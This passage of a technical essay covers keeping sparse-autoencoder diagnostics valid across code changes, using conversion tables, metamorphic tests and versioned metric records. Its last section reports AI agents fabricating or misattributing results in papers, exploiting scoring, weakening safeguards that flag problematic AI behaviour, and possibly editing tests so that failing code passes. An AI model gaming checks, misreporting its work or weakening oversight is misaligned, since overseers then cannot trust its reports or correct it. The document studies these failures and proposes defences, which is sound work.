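Conclusions about metrics can depend on the synthetic settings too. Chanin repeated the validity test on three altered versions of SynthSAEBench. The correlation between SCR and MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired more often. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and correlations between random rankings of five items have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the difference may be partly chance.

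The tests also cover only some designs. The 35 synthetic SAEs are all ordinary SAEs of five types, and Korznikov and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to transcoders or crosscoders.

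## Practices that keep diagnostics valid when code changes

An audit tests a metric as one version of the code computes it, and research code changes quickly. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists three versions of the library released on a single day in October 2025. One began rescaling the decoders of TopK SAEs during training. Another changed the default behavior of the evaluation function `run_evals()` to match the command-line version of the same evaluation, so before that release the two could presumably give different scores for the same SAE. Researchers can't repeat a full audit after every such change, but they can use quicker checks to find out which metrics still measure what they used to.

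### One code change from start to finish

Suppose a team trains SAEs on batches of 4,096 inputs with the 2023 design, which uses a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and decoder vectors of length one. The team then switches to JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, lets the decoder norms vary and raises the batch size to 32,768, and the dashboard code still runs without edits.

| Dashboard number | Verdict | Reason |
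|---|---|---|
| Squared error per input | Still valid | It depends only on the inputs and reconstructions |
| Pooled FVU | Still valid | Same reason; the larger batch shifts it by only about 0.02%, through the batch mean |
| Increase in the language model's loss | Still valid | The text and the layer have not changed |
| L0 | Still valid | Both methods leave it as an outcome, and decoder norms don't affect it |
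| Average activation and L1 sum | Valid after conversion | Multiply each activation by its decoder norm |
| Features active above 0.5 | Valid after conversion | Apply the cutoff to scaled activations |
| Dead features, with a window of 2,441 steps | Valid after conversion | Set the window to 10 million inputs, which now takes 305 steps |
| Share of features that fire in a batch | Valid after conversion | Count over a fixed number of inputs |
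| Any curve plotted by training step | Valid after conversion | Step 100,000 used to mean 410 million inputs and now means 3.3 billion |
| Penalty coefficient | Retire | It used to multiply a sum of activations and now multiplies a count |
| Total training loss | Retire | It adds a penalty in different units |
| Check that every decoder norm is one | Retire | The norms now vary by design |

The share of SAE features that fire in a batch depends on the batch size, which is easy to overlook because the share looks like a property of the SAE. A feature that fires on one input in 10,000 has a 34% chance of firing at least once in a batch of 4,096 and a 96% chance in a batch of 32,768.

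L0 is still defined the same way, but the team should be careful when comparing its values from before and after the change. A JumpReLU SAE has no activations below its thresholds, so it may have fewer of the very weak activations that inflate L0 under an L1 penalty. Sixty active features could then account for more of the signal than sixty did before.

Suppose the unconverted dashboard shows L0 falling from 62 to 60, the L1 sum from 38 to 12, dead features from 980 to 45 and FVU from 0.12 to 0.11. The new method seems to have cut activation by two thirds and revived nearly every dead feature. After conversion, the L1 sum is 41 and the dead count is 960, which leaves only the small improvement in FVU.

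The total loss cannot be converted between methods. Anthropic warned in 2024 that losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable, even within one method.

### One standard form for every measurement

The team can avoid most of these conversions by bringing every SAE into the same form before measuring it. At each evaluation, the code copies the SAE, folds the decoder norms to one, rescales the thresholds to match and puts the inputs on an agreed scale. It then computes every metric on the copy. Older SAEs already have norms of one, so folding doesn't change them. The code should also compare the copy's reconstructions with the original's on one batch, which would catch a fold that didn't rescale the thresholds.

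Researchers need to record the input scale separately. SAELens changed its trainer to fold the estimated normalisation factor into the SAE after training and to log it. A researcher can use the logged value to convert activations between the training scale and the model's original scale.

Some designs have no equivalent with decoder norms of one. When SAELens added temporal SAEs, which use information from earlier tokens, its developers disallowed folding for them. Crosscoders can be folded, but they have several possible standard forms. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3, a chat decoder norm of 2 and a base decoder norm of 1. Its activation becomes 6 if folding uses the chat norm, 3 if it uses the base norm and 9 if it uses their sum. Any of these can be the standard if the team records which one it chose.

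### Tests that change the SAE and expect the same answer

Software engineers usually test a program by comparing its output with a correct answer, but for most trained SAEs nobody knows the correct L1 sum or dead count in advance. For programs without a known answer, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* changing the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checking for that effect. For example, a programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that the program gives the same value for $\pi-1.234$.

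The free scale of each feature supplies a test of this kind: rescaling a feature's weights should leave every dashboard number unchanged.

```python
def test_rescaling(sae, x):
    c = random_choice([0.25, 0.5, 2.0, 4.0], size=m)   # one factor per feature
    twin = copy(sae)
    twin.W_enc *= c
    twin.b_enc *= c
    twin.threshold *= c
    twin.W_dec /= c[:, None]

    assert close(twin(x), sae(x))                  # same reconstructions
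    old, new = metrics(sae, x), metrics(twin, x)
    for name in old:
        assert close(old[name], new[name]), name
```

In the worked example, this test would fail at the L1 sum, the average activation and the cutoff of 0.5, and each failure would show which metric needs converting. If the SAE used TopK and ranked features by raw activation, the test would fail earlier, when it compares reconstructions. The factors are powers of two because computers multiply by these exactly, except when the numbers are extremely large or small. With other factors, rounding could push an activation across its threshold and make a correct metric fail.

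Other changes test other assumptions:

| Change | What should happen | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every input twice | Averages and ratios stay the same | A metric that adds up over the batch instead of averaging |
| Split the data into unequal batches and combine the results | Every metric stays the same | Batch averages combined without weights |
| Add one vector to every input and to the decoder bias, with an encoder that subtracts that bias | FVU and L0 stay the same | A denominator that uses raw length instead of variance |
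| Multiply the inputs, biases and thresholds by 3 | FVU and L0 stay the same, and squared error grows ninefold | A cutoff or denominator in fixed units |
| Reorder the features | Every total stays the same | Encoder and decoder rows that no longer match |

Suppose L0 is 80 on a batch of 1,000 inputs and 40 on a batch of 3,000. The correct overall value is 50, but code that averages the two batch values gives 60.

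The best evidence for this kind of testing comes from ordinary machine learning. In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2011) applied it to classification programs and found real faults in Weka, a widely used toolkit. They also planted small faults in the code. The tests caught many of these, while checking only that the classifier reached its expected accuracy was not enough. Similarly, a faulty SAE program can have an ordinary loss curve.

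A function that returns 64 whatever the SAE does would pass every one of these tests in which the result should not change. Researchers therefore also need tests with a known answer.

### Planted dead features and fake reconstructions

The most direct way to test a dead-feature counter is to run it on firing records the programmer made up. The test below uses three such records at two batch sizes and doesn't need an SAE.

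```python
def test_dead_counter():
    for batch in (4_096, 32_768):
        tracker = DeadTracker(n_features=3, window=10_000_000)
        for start in range(0, 12_000_000, batch):
            fired = [False,                        # never fires
                     start == 0,                   # fires once, then stops
                     start % 5_000_000 < batch]    # fires every 5 million inputs
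            tracker.update(fired, n_inputs=batch)
        assert tracker.dead() == [True, True, False]
```

If the counter internally stores its window as 2,441 steps, the test passes at the smaller batch size, where 12 million inputs take about 2,930 steps. It fails at the larger batch size, where the same inputs take only 367 steps, so the counter has not yet marked anything as dead. Testing only the old batch size would miss the error.

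Researchers can also create dead features in a copy of a real SAE by setting ten encoder biases to a very large negative number. After a full window of data, the dead count should rise by however many of those ten features were alive before. This checks the whole path from the encoder to the dashboard, including any step that excludes dead features from a later average.

Reconstruction scores need to be tested on fake reconstructions rather than fake features. The simplest test uses a predictor that always outputs the mean of the data, which should have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1, an L0 of 0 and no live features. A few more test cases can distinguish between formulas that give the same result on the easy ones.

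| Fake reconstruction | Correct pooled FVU | What a wrong formula would give |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of the data | 1 | 0.04 if the code divides by raw squared length |
| Halfway between the mean and the input | 0.25 | 0.5 if the code forgets to square the distances |
| Exact on distant tokens, the mean on near ones | 0.01 | 0.5 if the code averages the ratios of single tokens |
| The exact input | 0 | Above 0 if inputs and reconstructions are out of order |

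The top row assumes data with a mean of length 5 and a variance of 1. In the third row, the squared distance from the mean is 100 for half the tokens and 1 for the other half. A test that used only the mean and the exact input would not detect the error in the unsquared formula, which gives correct values for those two cases but is wrong everywhere between them.

*The ML Test Score*, by Google engineers (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), recommends a similar control for commercial systems. It lists 28 tests in four groups: data, model, infrastructure and monitoring. One of the model tests checks whether a much simpler model does just as well. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with excellent data checks and no monitoring scores zero.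 An interpretability team could borrow the distinction between manual and automatic checks without adopting the whole rubric, which is meant for products that run for years.

### Old and new metrics on the same checkpoints

When a team changes a metric and a training method at the same time, the chart mixes the two effects. Saved checkpoints make it possible to separate them. The team runs both versions of the metric on SAEs from before and after the change:

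| Explained variance | Old metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| Old SAE | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| New SAE | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A dashboard that switched both the SAE and the metric on the same day would show a drop from 0.82 to 0.80, because the new metric gives lower values. Within either column, though, the new SAE is better by 0.03 or 0.04.

Psychologists face a version of this problem when they translate a questionnaire or give it to a different population. They call a questionnaire invariant if two people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993) worked out the conditions in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. In the usual linear model, a person in group $g$ with trait level $\eta$ has the score

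$$x = a_g + b_g\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error. If the translated version has the same $b$ but an $a$ that is 3 points higher, researchers can compare people within each language. They can't compare the average scores of the two languages, because a gap of 3 points would appear even if the trait were equally common in both.

When a diagnostic changes, some old values can be converted to the new version and others must be recomputed. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation in loss recovered affects every SAE at one layer in the same way, so the same linear formula converts all their old values. Letting decoder norms vary changes the raw L1 sum by a different factor for each feature, so no single linear formula can convert it. To check whether conversion is possible, the team can run both versions of the metric on ten or twenty checkpoints and plot the old values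 against the new ones. It can convert the old values if the points lie on a straight line, but has to recompute them if the order of the SAEs changes.

SAE researchers have one advantage over psychologists because a saved SAE is the same each time they measure it, while a person who answers two questionnaires may tire or remember earlier answers.

A small edit to evaluation code can shift a metric by as much as a worthwhile training improvement does. Anthropic's team wrote in its April 2024 update that it was generally excited by a training change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%. If each evaluation batch has 100 inputs and the code measures variance around the batch's own mean, the denominator of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is about 1% too small on average. Committing metric changes separately from training changes makes such effects easier to trace.

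SAEBench is a partial precedent. When Karvonen and colleagues released the full version in 2025, they kept the earlier results on Neuronpedia separately and left their original post online for comparability. They described their changes to the ReLU training code as minor, yet the finding about feature absorption reversed. Readers could not have noticed the reversal if the new results had silently replaced the old ones. Keeping the releases separate doesn't explain the reversal, however, because the team also standardised other training settings. To explain it, someone would have to run the current evaluation on the old SAEs.

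### Records that outlast a definition

A team can recompute a metric later only if it kept what the metric was made from. A logged FVU of 0.20 can't be turned into a different version of FVU, but the sums behind it can. The variance of the data needs only three totals, the number of inputs $N$, the sum of the vectors and the sum of their squared lengths:

$$\sum_n\|\mathbf{x}_n-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|_2^2 = \sum_n\|\mathbf{x}_n\|_2^2-\frac{1}{N}\Big\|\sum_n\mathbf{x}_n\Big\|_2^2$$

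For example, 1,000 inputs might have squared lengths that add up to 26,000 and a vector sum of length 5,000. The right-hand side is then $26{,}000-25{,}000=1{,}000$. Dividing the summed squared errors by 1,000 gives pooled FVU, and dividing them by 26,000 gives the raw-length version. Totals can be added across batches of any size. The code should keep them in 64-bit precision, because the formula subtracts one large number from another that may be nearly equal.

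To track dead features, a training run can record how many times each feature fires in every million inputs. After the run has ended, a researcher can then identify dead features using a window of 10 million, 50 million or 100 million inputs. With 131,072 features and eight bytes per count, each record takes about one megabyte, and a run of a billion inputs takes about a gigabyte. These totals aren't enough to calculate the per-token version of FVU, which needs its own running sum, or to apply a new activation cutoff, which needs a histogram of scaled activations.

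Each number also needs a name that identifies its definition. An entry for the dead count might read:

```text
name:        dead_features, version 3
definition:  no activation above 0 in the last 10,000,000 inputs
form:        decoder norms folded to one
role:        target (auxiliary loss on)
code:        library release and commit
```

The version number matters most when a metric's meaning changes but its name doesn't, as happened with absorption. The original metric, from Chanin and colleagues, tested whether removing a feature changed the model's output. That test doesn't work in later layers, where the model has already moved the information to another token. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced it with a test of how much the feature contributes to a classifier's direction. The new test works at every layer, but its scores are not interchangeable with the original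 ones.

The entry should include the code's release and commit as well as the settings, because the same settings can have different effects in different versions. For example, SAELens stores a configuration file with each SAE and encourages users to copy its values as a starting point. Someone who copied a TopK configuration from before October 2025 into a later version of the library would also get the decoder rescaling.

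The label "role" records whether a number was a setting, an outcome or a target in that run, so readers know whether it could have come out differently. It is also useful to log a setting's effect alongside it, as SAELens does for Matching Pursuit SAEs. These SAEs stop adding features when the remaining error falls below a threshold or they reach a maximum number of steps, and SAELens logs the share of inputs that stopped because of the error threshold. If that share is zero, the threshold has no effect and L0 depends on the other stopping rules. According to the documentation, the threshold doesn't adjust to the size of the inputs, so a suitable value can be 10 or even 50 in some layers.

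### Do these practices reduce errors?

None of the interpretability studies described so far measured whether these practices reduce errors. The support for them comes from known failures they would have caught and from evidence on other kinds of software, such as Xie and colleagues' experiments with planted faults.

Early commit messages in SAELens include "Fixed typo that threw out half of activations" and "fix mean of loss which broke in last commit". The next commit reads "still hadn't fixed the issue, now fixed". Another early commit switched to loss metrics that don't depend on batch size, and a later one added a test "that sparsity counts get updated correctly". These commits are evidence that such errors occur and that the developers considered tests worth writing, but they don't show how many errors the tests prevented.

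A direct study could adapt the design of *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which planted 36 errors in a research paper written by AI agents and asked eight machine-learning researchers to review it. Four had only the paper and its code, and four also had AI agents that could answer questions about the work. Interpretability researchers could plant errors in a training library and count how many people find with and without the tests. They would need more participants, because with four people in each group one unusually good reviewer can change the result. They should also give both groups the same general AI tools. The code-only group in *DiscoveryAgent* could not use any, so the comparison combines the effect of the question-answering agents with the effect of having any AI help.

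The main drawback of these practices is probably that they slow exploration. The tests above take seconds to run, but someone has to update them whenever the SAE gains a new kind of threshold or normalisation, and most research ideas are dropped before that effort becomes worthwhile. Anthropic asks readers to treat its monthly updates like comments from a colleague at a lab meeting, and quick notebook experiments deserve similar tolerance. Requiring tests makes sense once a number is used outside the notebook, such as in a comparison between methods, a shared dashboard or a paper.

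Teams also risk standardising a metric before anyone knows whether it is good. A laboratory that had built its dashboards around raw L1 in 2023 would have had a reason to resist free decoder norms. The same could happen with SCR, which the 2026 audit advises against using. Version numbers reduce this risk because they let a team replace a metric without losing the old results, but the team may still be tempted to keep a familiar chart.

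Passing tests can also create false confidence. All the tests above check that code computes its stated formula and that the formula doesn't depend on irrelevant details, but not whether a better score means better features. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that an SAE trained with too low an L0 learns features that mix several concepts, yet that SAE would pass all of these tests. A test can also repeat its author's mistake. The researchers behind SPD believed that negative importances were harmless, so a test they wrote at the time would probably have allowed them.

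### AI agents that write the code and watch the runs

AI agents now write much of the code that computes these diagnostics, and they also monitor training runs. The SAELens release that added temporal SAEs includes a commit called "clauded temporal SAE integration", which suggests that Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first draft. A later commit in the same release fixes uninitialised encoder weights, though it is unclear who introduced that error.

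OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

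The 79% doesn't measure the share of faulty runs that agents caught. If 80 of 100 runs are healthy, an agent that always reports no problem is right 80 times but misses every faulty run. Whether those 80 correct reports would count as successes depends on how OpenAI scored the tasks. A diagnostic whose meaning has changed is also harder to catch than a crash or a sudden rise in the loss, because the chart can look healthy. In the worked example, the dead count fell from 980 to 45, and a monitor set up to detect problems would have no reason to flag that drop.

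Researchers also have less time to check each piece of work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement.

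The clearest evidence of undetected errors comes from agents that write whole papers. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems each, mostly in physics, chemistry and materials science, and required a paper with code and logs for each problem. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The agents also repeatedly checked their own work too leniently.

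The 84% failure rate depends on which model judges the submissions. The official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the most passes, 11 out of 15. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different model grade 30 of the submissions, and it passed twice as many as the official judge did.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but the agent had taken them from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Loosely named diagnostics make this kind of error more likely. If a log contains an explained variance of 0.95 for one layer and 0.89 for another, or for two versions of the formula, an agent can easily report the wrong one, and a reader who searches the log will still find the number there.

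Searching for a reported number is a poor way to check its source. In data from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this method accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed values. They built a program that also tests whether the words around a number match the labels of its supposed source better than those of nearby values. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims that the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were correct too. An AI model with the same evidence recognised more of the correct claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The researchers recommend using the program and the model together, and sending uncertified claims to a person instead of treating them as false. Both should work better when every logged value includes its run, checkpoint and definition, although the study did not test this.

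Agents can also find errors that people miss. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of statistical time-series analyses. The most serious problems that only the AI reviewers raised were in code that ran without an error but computed the wrong quantity. Diagnostics fail in the same way after a method change. Agents given extra guidance on statistical methods shifted their attention to whether the method was complete. A team that gives its review agent a long checklist might therefore want a second review without one.

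Some agents report problems without being asked. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), agents working on research problems reported that the operator's checking program crashed because of unfilled placeholders and that another routine produced invalid gradients. Agents also exploited the scoring in four incidents. In two of them, they described the exploit in their own reports before the operator found it in the scores. Reading such reports takes little effort, but here it would have revealed only half of the incidents.

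An agent that can edit both the training code and the tests can make a failing test pass by changing the test. This risk is realistic, since EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Teams can keep metric definitions, planted answers and fake reconstructions in a separate repository that agents can read but not change, and require a person to approve any new version of a metric. They can also withhold a few planted cases from the agents, so that code written to pass the visible tests must also give the right answers on the hidden ones.
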